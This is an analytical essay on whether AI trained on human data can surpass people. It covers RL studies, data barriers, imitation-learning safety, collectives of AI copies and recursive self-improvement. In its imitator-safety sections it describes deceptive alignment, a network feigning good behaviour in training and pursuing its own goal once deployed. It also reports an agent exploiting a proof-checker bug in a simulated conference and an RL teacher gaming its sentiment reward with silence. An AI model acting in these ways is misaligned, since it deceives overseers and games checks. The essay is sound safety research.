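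The most favourable results for RL come from agents, which act over several turns and see what happens after each. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions such as the nationality of a certain film's director, where the agent needs the result of one search to make the next. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the base model solved 77, a model trained to imitate expert searches solved 73, and the RL-trained model solved 81. RL gained five questions over the base model and lost one, which could easily be chance. The comparison with imitation is stronger, because RL gained nine questions and lost one after training on the same 200 problems.

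*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also found that RL-trained agents stayed ahead of the base model on four tasks as the number of attempts grew. The advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when the agents had only a few turns. The trained agents' individual actions were on average no better than the base model's.

This last finding helps clarify the dispute. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a model gets each step right 80 percent of the time, so it completes the task about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 98 percent per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. In one sense the model has learned nothing new, because each correct step was already likely before training, but it can now do a task it almost never completed before.

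As Wu and colleagues note, a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so the base model could in principle produce any solution. A program that plays Go at random could likewise produce any game. AlphaGo Zero's training could be described as making good games more likely, and it produced the best player in the world. The fact that RL only changes probabilities is therefore not evidence of a ceiling. Any ceiling depends on how far RL can change them before the model runs out of problems that it sometimes solves.

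By late 2026, most of these findings suggested that ordinary RL on familiar problems mainly makes a model more reliable, while RL on long tasks, or on new combinations of known skills, can extend what it is able to do. Cai and colleagues extended it further by giving models a few worked solutions to problems just beyond their ability, 20 problems at a time, before each round of RL. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. But the solutions came from a teacher, and the most capable model has no stronger model to provide them.

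All of these experiments used small models, with at most 32 billion weights, and far less computation than the leading companies can afford, so they are better evidence about how RL works than about how far it can improve a model.

### Four proposed barriers

Even if RL can add abilities, progress might still stop near human level for another reason, most obviously a shortage of data. Tom Davidson argues against this in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. He accepts that limited data already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs, but argues that better algorithms get the same ability from less data and that researchers looking for them can use the same data in every experiment. He expects AI systems that do AI research to find a method that learns from as few examples as a person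 needs.

Davidson also argues that such a method would work on tasks it was not designed for. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the learning algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both. This is a good reply to the claim that every job would need its own millions of examples. It is a weaker reply to the worry that data will run short before AI can do AI research well, and Davidson considers a data bottleneck plausible at that stage. Genewein and colleagues think that training on data from a model's own interactions, in simulation and in the real world, might overcome the shortage fairly smoothly.

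Developers could also run out of better data. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data they can get from human experts or from things people have built. Much recent progress has come from moving closer to this ceiling. For example, companies pay bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and turn existing software into exercises where an AI system has to reproduce it. Developers can't collect data above the ceiling, so a system would have to create it, either by thinking for a long time to write demonstrations better than any it had seen or by inventing exercises harder than anything people have built.

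Davidson expects progress to slow but not stop when it passes the ceiling of human data. He thinks good data can still be made beyond that point because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. If three successive improvements would have taken 12, 8 and 6 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 9 months, so progress still speeds up. The argument depends on the proportional slowdown staying about the same. If the difficulty of making good data grew by a larger factor at each level, each improvement could take longer than the last and progress could level off. There is little evidence either way, although Davidson notes that data in many areas is already near the ceiling. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

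Davidson's "paradigm tax" is a related obstacle. Current models know the transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If an AI system invented a replacement, no such literature would exist, and the system might understand its own invention less well than the design it replaced. A single write-up would not be enough, because models need to see a concept in many contexts. Developers could have AI write many varied examples, or find training methods that need fewer of them. Davidson expects either approach to take time but not to stop progress.

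A deeper barrier might be conceptual. Human text uses concepts that people have already formed, and a model trained on it might become extremely good at using them without forming better ones. This would explain the failures in *OMEGA* and *Select and Improve*. Go is a counterexample, since AlphaGo Zero found opening patterns that human players had not known, but Go has only a board and a few rules. To find new concepts in biology or economics, a system may have to work from measurements and experiments. These are slower and more expensive than games, so the need for them would limit how fast progress happens more than how far it can go.

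The last barrier is measurement. Developers improve what they can measure, and nobody has a practical test of general ability far above the human level. The Legg–Hutter score is impossible to compute, and people cannot easily write an exam for a system whose knowledge far exceeds their own. One partial solution is to let systems compete, as in chess, where programs' ratings have continued to rise long after humans stopped being competitive. Another is to combine many tests into one scale by comparing models that have taken several of them. Genewein and colleagues consider such a scale a sound basis for extrapolation. The scale still needs tests that the best systems fail, and many tests have already become too easy, according to the International AI Safety Report (2025), which Genewein and colleagues cite.

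### Mathematics in 2026

A perfect score on an ordinary mathematics test would not show that a model had gone beyond what people know, because somebody already knows each answer. Open problems are a better test. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, candidate refutations of a central conjecture about how hard some computing problems are, and a proof of a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers.

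The list also includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated with AI in a single batch. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. A Lean proof rules out mistakes in the reasoning, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that the result is new and interesting. It would be premature to count all the manuscripts as discoveries.

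A much smaller number would be enough to settle the narrow question, because one correct proof of something that no person could prove means the model has produced knowledge that was not in its human data. It might have done so by combining known techniques, as in the experiments with $f(g(x))$, but human mathematicians often do the same. The results alone do not show how much of this ability came from RL and how much from larger models or more computation per problem.

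### Work that is hard to check

Mathematics is also where one would expect AI to first exceed the limits of human data, because a proof can be checked without knowing how to find it. *SARL* (2026) describes current RL's dependence on such checks as a bottleneck, since many tasks have no agreed right answer. No equivalent of the proof checker Lean can verify that a research question is good, a settlement is fair or a company strategy is sensible.

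In AI research, a program can check whether code runs, but not whether an experiment was worth doing. Davidson notes that there is plenty of data on coding but much less that demonstrates good research judgement.

Skill in checkable work might carry over to other work, but the small experiments so far give little support for this. In the study by Zhai and colleagues, a model trained on searches could solve 84 out of 100 mathematics problems, the same number as before the training. Davidson, who expects very fast progress overall, writes that generalisation from RL still seems fairly limited. He thinks that if this continues, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build exercises for most parts of AI research before AI can automate it.

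### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, let alone superintelligence, however large they become. He thinks text captures too little about the world. He has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models have read, and the child has learned from it how objects move and what happens when somebody pushes them. LeCun wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions, and that use those predictions to plan.

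He has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one piece of text at a time. If each piece has a chance $e$ of taking the answer off course, an answer of $n$ pieces stays on course with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. This formula holds only if the model never recovers from a mistake. Zhu and colleagues tested recovery by inserting a wrong action and letting the agent continue. On a coding task, the base model still succeeded 22.9 percent of the time and the RL-trained model 38.5 percent. Models can therefore recover from mistakes, and this is among the abilities that RL improves most.

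The argument about text is harder to dismiss. It may well explain why models are so much better at mathematics than at physical tasks, and the advances of 2026 came mostly in areas where text or code is enough. But human-level AI, as defined here, doesn't have to handle objects well. Even if LeCun is right, the limit he describes applies to language models, and he has proposed an alternative. AI would stay near or below human level only until that alternative, or another one, worked.

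### What is left of the ceiling

A system trained on human data can surpass people. Chess models did slightly better than the players they imitated, and with reinforcement learning and enough computation, language models have gone beyond existing human results in at least some areas of mathematics. Nine years earlier, AlphaGo Zero had shown that human examples were unnecessary where a clear rule determined the winner.

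Human data may limit progress in some skills but not others. A system can become much better than people at a skill if there is a way to tell its better attempts from its worse ones without relying on human judgement, and if it succeeds often enough to learn from the difference. Where either condition is missing, its skill may stay near that of the best people it learned from. Such a system could be far better at mathematics than any mathematician but choose research projects no better than a good professor does, and so fall short of superintelligence.

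Even this limit might be temporary, because much of the work that is hard to check eventually has an outcome, such as whether a drug works or a company's strategy makes money. But those outcomes can take years to arrive, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of millions of games in three days.

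## Whether an imitator of people would be safe

A system that learned only by imitating people would lack the abilities that come from reinforcement learning (RL), but it might also be much safer. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction:

1. No person has ever gained total control over humanity.
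2. Very few people who gained it would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person.
4. Training selects for output that nobody can tell from a person's, and an advanced imitator would be good at producing it.
5. So an advanced imitator would very probably not cause extinction.

Premise 1 is true, but it may be weaker evidence than it seems. When Grilo (2024) shared *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett objected that nobody has controlled humanity because nobody has been able to, which doesn't show what people would do if they could. Barnett agreed that imitators are probably safe, but only because he expected them to be too weak to take over. Grilo replied that most people stop wanting more power beyond a certain point, and that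 a good imitator would share this trait. Barnett said he would be surprised if fewer than 10 percent of people would take 10 trillion dollars without others' consent, given the chance.

Barnett seems right about premise 1. A single human-level system may be safe because it can't conquer the world any more than the person it imitates can. The argument that a much more powerful imitator would be safe has to rest on premise 2, and there is no direct evidence of how people would behave with that much power.

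### Goal-directed parts inside an imitator

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections. In most of them, part of the imitator acquires its own goal and takes over the output.

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested one way an imitator of people could be dangerous. Predicting people well sometimes requires choosing what to attend to and what to work out next. A subroutine that makes these choices has the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources, and a capable enough subroutine would recognise this and try to get control.

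Cohen and Hutter point out that an accurate prediction is a very short-term goal, which gives little reason to seize power. Their main reply is that the subroutine needs some model of what each action leads to in order to choose between them, and the simplest adequate model covers only the computation in progress. In that model, attending to a certain word makes the prediction better or worse, and then the computation ends. A model in which the same choice also affects the outside world needs an extra part. Nothing in the subroutine's experience supports that part, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no effect outside the machine until it produces its output.

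An imitator has to know a lot about the Earth to predict people, and the Earth includes the computer. Cohen and Hutter argue that this knowledge doesn't supply the extra part. To choose, the subroutine must predict what would follow from actions it doesn't take, and a description of the Earth contains only the actions it does take. The subroutine still needs something that connects the other options to one particular machine. This is a good argument for a network whose output has never affected what it sees next. It seems weaker for an agent trained over many turns, because each action changes the later inputs and a model of outside effects helps the agent score well.

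Deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, is the possibility that a network behaves well during training only to avoid being changed. A network trained to imitate people might contain a subagent, a part that plans towards a lasting goal unrelated to imitation. The subagent would work out that training will alter its weights if the network's output differs from what a person would do, and that its output will affect the world once the developer deploys the network. It would therefore let the network imitate people well until deployment, then pursue its own goal. During training, the network's output would look the same as an honest imitator's.

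Hubinger and colleagues said only that this might happen, and their examples were RL agents. Cohen and Hutter doubt that an imitator's subagent would form the necessary beliefs. Training rewards the subagent for helping with the current prediction, so it doesn't need to believe that anything comes after that prediction, let alone deployment.

Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the subagent could protect itself. Another part of the network must be calculating what a person would do, and during training the subagent only approves the result, which a fixed "yes" would do just as well. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the prediction, so it would tend to repurpose the subagent's weights for improving the prediction. The subagent can only approve or refuse, which gives it almost no control over how a very large number of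 weights change. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to recognise both pictures and music, then gradually loses its skill with music when it trains only on pictures. They concede that the argument is not conclusive and is harder to make when the subagent shares weights with the part that imitates, and they offer no experiment to support it.

In the first of the four remaining objections, Paul Christiano (2016) suggested that a predictor might come to attribute its data to intelligent beings in a simulated world, who imitate people accurately until a well-timed "mistake" serves their interests. Cohen and Hutter reply that the same explanation without the beings is simpler and fits the data equally well. David Krueger (2019) noted that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one.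 Cohen and Hutter answer that this rule would fit the data badly, because no person has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world.

In a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, an AI system comes to see its recent actions as the origin story of a superintelligence and continues the story. One reply is that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of the author's text wouldn't contain a plan that works. Yudkowsky (2023) argues that anything able to simulate human planning can itself plan, and that a planner would discover that controlling people is useful. Cohen and Hutter respond that simulating a plan is different from carrying it out, and that an imitator only needs to simulate ordinary human planning.

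Both replies about deceptive alignment depend on how the system is trained. One assumes that training scores each prediction separately, and the other assumes gradient descent and depends on the network's design. The remaining replies rely on what people do and write, or on a general preference for simple explanations that fit all the data. Cohen and Hutter put much more trust in arguments that don't depend on a network's design, because nobody knows what future AI will look like.

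### What the conclusion leaves out

The conclusion is only about extinction. People commit fraud, run dictatorships and start wars, so an excellent imitator could do all of these too.

Premise 4 also depends on imitation staying good in situations unlike the training data. An early mistake can put the system in a position no person would have got into, where it has no examples to follow. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) address this in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* with an imitator that can ask the person it imitates for help. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge has an upper bound. The requests for help become rare over time. Ordinary language models don't work this way, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

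The people imitated may also be malicious. Geoffrey Miller raised this in the forum discussion, pointing to religious extremists and to radical environmentalists who have called for human extinction. Grilo answered that such groups will not train the most powerful models, citing a cost of 630 million dollars for Google's Gemini. But they wouldn't need to, because a user with the right prompt might get an imitation of an extremist from a model trained on everyone. The main protection would then be the limited ability of the person imitated.

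### Predicting people under unusual conditions

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to get more from an imitator than people ordinarily write. It treats a language model as a predictor of whatever its training data could have recorded. The model takes a prompt as evidence that certain text exists and infers what sort of world would contain it. If the prompt shows a researcher starting a project and then the title page of her report a year later, a good enough predictor has to infer what she would have found in that year. In principle, this could produce the best work that any group of people could do, including work nobody has done yet.

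Researchers tried a simple version of this method with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by 2026. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), the model wrote that there is no single solution. When the researchers added that the document was a technical report from ARC, a research group in the field, the model wrote a report that claimed to present a full solution but didn't provide one. The method is limited because an operator can specify what a document looks like, but not that its contents are true.

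A more serious danger is that the model predicts text written by an AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human players in 1990 and from a program in 2022. As AI improves, a request for outstanding work becomes more likely to make the model predict an AI author, and that author might be hostile.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to there being a hostile superintelligence that can plant any text the operator might ask for. If people had a 1 in 100 chance of producing the requested text, the model would put the probability that the AI wrote it at about 9 percent. If people had only a 1 in 100,000 chance, the probability that the AI wrote it would be 99 percent. The model would then write its best guess at what such an AI would publish to manipulate its readers. That text can be harmful even if the model is only at human level, just as it would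 be unwise to take advice from a person trying to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. Cohen and Hutter's reply to Branwen does not cover this case, because they assume a human author.

Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies, each with a gap:

- The prompt could describe a world where advanced AI is less likely, for instance because a disaster destroyed the chip factories. This can't remove the chance that a hostile AI already existed before the disaster.
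- Developers could train only on older text, which would make the model less useful.
- They could filter AI-written text out of the data, but an AI could still influence what people write.
- They could split a project into many short pieces that people could plausibly have written. If each piece independently has a probability $p$ of coming from a hostile AI, one should expect such a piece after about $1/p$ of them, and feeding one result into the next makes the whole sequence less believable as human work.

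Predictions can also influence what they predict. If investors act on a model's forecast that a share price will fall, the price may fall because of the forecast. A predictor that took this into account might favour forecasts that make the world more predictable, whether or not that is good for people.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that careful prompting might safely get a model to do anything people could conceivably do, and that asking for more is unsafe. On this view, an operator who wants imitation to stay safe has to keep requests well below the level of superintelligence, even if the model is capable of more.

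### What reinforcement learning changes

Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with RL agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than to be human-like. Premise 4 describes only the pretraining of current models, so how much of the argument still applies depends on how far RL moves them from human behaviour.

Developers often limit this movement by penalising the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model, the same measure of distance that appears in the prediction loss. If the trained model always does something that the base model gave a 1 in 22,000 chance, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 22,000, or about 10 nats.

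The penalty keeps the model close to an imitator of people, but Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that such a model can still behave very differently from people. In a new situation, a careful imitator can't be certain what a person would do, so it gives some probability to behaviour that no person would show. It gives more of this probability to simple behaviour than to complicated behaviour. If some of this simple behaviour earns a high reward, RL can make it the norm while the model diverges little from the imitator.

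They prove this for an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about people and gives more weight to shorter ones. Take any such hypothesis and add a clause: after some event $E$, do whatever earns a high reward. If $E$ has never happened, both versions fit all the data equally well, and the new one is only slightly longer, so the imitator can't rule it out. After $E$, a policy can therefore get close to the highest possible reward while its divergence from the imitator stays below about

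$$K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(x)\big)+d$$

up to a constant factor for the units. $K$ is the length of the shortest description, as in the Legg–Hutter score. $U$ is the goal the reward stands for, $v$ is the level of reward to be exceeded, $\xi(x)$ is the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far, and $d$ is a small constant. The amount of human data doesn't appear in the formula. More data helps only because new events become harder to describe briefly, and this happens extremely slowly.

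In their experiment, Cohen and colleagues had Mixtral, an openly available language model, play a student in a written conversation. An RL-trained copy of Mixtral played the teacher. A small sentiment model scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the teacher's reward. They gave the teacher a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation, an approach they consider more robust than the usual penalty.

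With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently. The teacher used most of the budget on the first few empty messages, because after those the base model predicted more silence. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same budget.

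GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the one with less RL or none.

| Comparison | Less RL judged better | Less RL judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student worried about being a bother. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from human behaviour than from the model of human behaviour, as the theory predicts. The base model could also produce a silent teacher but almost never did, so it is little reassurance about safety that, as Yue and colleagues found, RL-trained models rarely solve problems their base model can't.

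A silent teacher is odd rather than dangerous, and both the reward and the models were crude by 2026 standards. The experiment also did not test one step of the theory, that near-maximal reward generally comes from simple behaviour. It is good evidence that a divergence penalty can fail to keep a model human-like, but it does not show how often this happens in the models people use.

Such a penalty doesn't keep a model at human level either. In the earlier example, a model that almost never finished a 50-step task began to finish it often once training raised its reliability per step from 80 to 98 percent. If the steps are independent and nothing else changes, the total divergence is

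$$50\left(0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.80}+0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.20}\right)\approx 7.6 \text{ nats}$$

which is within even the smaller of the two budgets.

Hubinger and colleagues are less sure that RL ends the imitation. They suggest that RL with a divergence penalty may work like a prompt, so that the trained model still predicts text, but of the kind that earns a high reward. Even if they are right, the model might be predicting what an AI would write, and the developer would have specified what the predictions are conditioned on only indirectly, through the reward.

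Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with the kind of imitator that asks for help. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability it has under any still-plausible hypothesis about the person. If the correct hypothesis is among them, anything the person would never do gets a probability of zero, and RL with limited divergence from the imitator can't raise it. When the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person what to do. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this well for a large model. Cohen and colleagues accept that ruling out radically inhuman behaviour could limit how capable the system becomes, and they aim for moderately superhuman performance.

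## Whether many human-level systems add up to a superintelligence

A limit on each AI system, whether from the training method or the developer's choice, does not necessarily limit what many systems can do together. No single engineer could design a modern processor, but a company with thousands of engineers can. Software is also much easier to multiply than people. A developer with one human-level system can start as many copies as its computers can run, each with all the skills of the original.

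### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing person or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

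Human-level software could plausibly reach speed and collective superintelligence without any copy becoming smarter, because faster chips speed up each copy and more chips allow more copies. Speed and numbers alone would not produce quality superintelligence, just as a thousand chimpanzees with a thousand years to think would not produce a proof in algebra.

Human-level minds may not face a barrier of that kind. Genewein and colleagues consider a current model trained on just as much text, but only on what people knew before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity. A million copies thinking in isolation might do no better. But people did develop the theory from that starting point, over centuries of building instruments, running experiments and sharing results. A collective of human-level systems that could do the same things might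 develop it too.

Bostrom also argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others. A large or fast workforce could do the research that leads to a smarter system. If he is right, capping each system's ability only delays quality superintelligence, unless there are also limits on what research the systems do.

### How many copies a developer could run

The machines that train a model can also run it, so the size of a training run gives a rough idea of how many copies could start work as soon as training ends. The numbers in this example are assumptions, not measurements of a real model.

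Suppose that training takes $5\times10^{26}$ operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The machines then perform

$$\frac{5\times10^{26}}{8.64\times10^{6}}\approx 5.8\times10^{19}\ \text{operations per second}$$

Suppose also that the finished model needs $2\times10^{11}$ operations per token, the short piece of text it generates in one step. The same machines can then generate about $2.9\times10^{8}$ tokens a second. If one worker produces 10 tokens a second, about three times the pace of speech, the machines can run 29 million workers at once.

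The real number would probably be much lower. Chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train a model, because they spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. A reasoning model also generates many intermediate reasoning tokens for each token of usable output, and the model may be larger than the example assumes. The table applies these corrections one after another.

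| Assumption | Workers at one time |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 29 million |
| Machines are a quarter as efficient when generating text | 7.2 million |
| Also, nine in ten tokens are reasoning | 720,000 |
| Also, each token takes five times as many operations | 145,000 |

Even 145,000 AI workers would put in about 600,000 person-years of work a year, because they can work 168 hours a week instead of 40. In about four months, they would work as many hours as the expert group in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, which puts in 200,000 person-years. On a hard problem, an hour of a median person's work is worth much less than an hour of an expert's, so the comparison is fairer if the AI workers are expert-level.

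Together, the three corrections reduce the number of workers by a factor of 200, but four years of current trends would more than cancel that reduction. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year.

An operator could run fewer copies at higher speed. At best, the total number of tokens would stay the same, so the machines could run 1,450 copies at a hundred times normal speed instead of 145,000 at normal speed. Each fast copy would finish a year of office work in about 20 hours. In practice, total output would fall somewhat, because chips generate text most efficiently when they serve many copies at once.

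### What limits a large group of copies

Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level copies, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to the step from AGI to ASI. Such a group would have advantages that no company has. Its operator could train one specialist and copy it to meet demand, and the copies could share what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to their weights. A human chief executive needs layers of managers because nobody can talk to 100,000 employees, but an AI chief executive might be able to. Later in the report, they more cautiously say that the main question may be whether such groups can handle most research and development or only a fairly narrow set of tasks.

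The copies would still have to coordinate, and every message a copy reads uses computation it could have spent on the task. A group of 145,000 copies has more than 10 billion possible pairs. Human organizations use managers and departments to reduce the number of messages, but people at the top then work from summaries that may leave out important information. A group of AIs could have the same problem.

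Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that $n$ copies each estimate some quantity, and that the correlation between any two copies' errors is $\rho$. Averaging their answers is only as good as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. If $\rho$ is 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent advisers. This is the same problem as in the chess example, where a majority vote removed scattered errors but reinforced a shared one.

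Different instructions or further training could make copies more varied. Genewein and colleagues think human groups owe their collective intelligence both to working in parallel and to the diversity that comes from specialisation. Today's AI groups gain mostly from working in parallel, and it is an open question how much more a group of near-identical models can gain. Shared errors matter less when a program can check the answers, because only one copy has to succeed, so a million attempts at a proof are useful even if all but one fail. When no program can check the answers, as with opinions about a company's strategy, a million similar ones are not much more useful than one.

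Some work also has to happen in sequence. If copies can share a fraction $p$ of a project, and $n$ of them do that part $n$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/n}$$

Under Amdahl's law, if 95 percent of a project's work can be split among copies of a system, the project can never go more than 20 times faster, however many copies join. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where Claude now generates code so fast that human review has become the constraint. Adding copies doesn't speed up sequential thinking, but running them faster does, so an operator could use a few fast copies for that part of the project.

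Running AI systems faster, or running more copies of them, does not shorten a physical experiment. A group of copies could run a thousand drug trials at once, but each trial would take as long as before, and the group could not use its results to design the next one until it had ended. Choosing experiments better would reduce the number needed, but that depends on how good the copies' judgement is.

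There is some direct evidence on teams of AI agents. According to Genewein and colleagues, recent studies examine how adding agents trades time against total tokens, and how this tradeoff depends on how the group is organised and how well the task divides. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Parallel agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings.

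The researchers scored success from 0 percent, the weak supervisor's unaided performance, to 100 percent, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computation. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from having a team, because Anthropic reports no result for a single agent with the same budget.

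A group that shares findings quickly can spread a bad method as easily as a good one. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference where agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others.

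Keeping each system at human level doesn't keep the group at human level on work that is easy to divide and check. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of one project, faster than the people responsible could fix them. A collective that excelled at such work would far exceed any human organisation at some tasks but might still fall short of ASI because it was weaker at others.

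### When automated research speeds itself up

AI research is the most important task a developer could give such a workforce, because it produces a better system that can do the next round of research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed every person in intelligence could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that an explosion need not follow, even if AI does all the research. The outcome depends on whether each improvement makes AI better at research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

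Their model follows a loop. More capable AI adds to research effort, more effort produces better algorithms, and better algorithms make the next AI more capable. Progress speeds up by itself, with the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed, if

$$r \times u \times s > 1$$

Here $r$ is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1 percent, $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability, and $s$ is the number of points that better algorithms add each time their efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. If their product is below 1, progress slows down unless somebody keeps adding researchers or computers. It doesn't have to stop, and with enough new computers it could still reach superintelligence.

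Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They set $r$ at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. Data on past models suggest that $s$ is about 6.5. So $u$ has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

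Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, AI may not have made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9 percent per point, since $4^{1/16}\approx1.09$. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, they would have had to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but appears to be getting stronger.

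This conclusion is sensitive to the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms, counting all stages of training, improve tenfold each year instead of threefold. If that is right and research inputs still triple, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent return they estimate. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain were twofold, the return would be about 4 percent per point, which is below the threshold for either rate of algorithmic improvement.

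Tom Davidson of Forethought expects data shortages to slow this loop without stopping it, but he concedes that a shortage of computing power could block it. Some algorithmic improvements help only when developers also train larger models. If algorithms improved half as fast when training compute wasn't growing, $r$ would halve, and the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' model would double to about 30 percent.

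### Evidence on the strength of the loop

Research usually gets harder as a field matures. Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues cite this estimate and reply that a company could start 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours by moving computers from other work, or within weeks by installing more. If effective compute keeps growing at its current rate, the company could run that many at the same cost after little more than a year. This is a good answer to a shortage of researchers, but the new researchers would also need computers for their experiments, which starting more copies doesn't provide.

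Even if a loop of AI improving AI starts to accelerate, it may soon stop. Suppose a model's computation consists of two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Eliminating all the compute used by that step would double the model's efficiency, but no further gains would be possible. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also think that AI could improve quickly at narrow tasks with checkable results, including much of AI research, without improving as quickly at the broader skills most other work requires.

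*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI self-improvement with three quantities: how much improvements in AI help research, how fast further improvements get harder to find, and how long a new capability takes to speed up research. Developers have to train, test and deploy a system before it can help them, so even a strong feedback loop might unfold slowly.

Anthropic published several measurements of its own progress in June 2026.

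| Measure | Earlier result | 2026 result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | low single digits, before February 2025 | over 80%, May | ignores the importance of the code |
| Code merged per engineer per day | level of 2024 | 8 times as much, second quarter | counts lines, not value |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, six months earlier | 76%, May | a Claude model is the judge |
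| Speed-up of a small training program | about 3 times, May 2025 | about 52 times, April | people fix the goal in advance |
| Choosing a better next research step than a person did | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April | covers only moments when the person took a detour |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training program four times faster, so Claude is already far better than people at this part of research. The evidence on judgement is much weaker. The model beat the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, but Anthropic had selected 129 moments at which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, so the result doesn't show that the model has better judgement overall. The test does show improvement from one model to the next.

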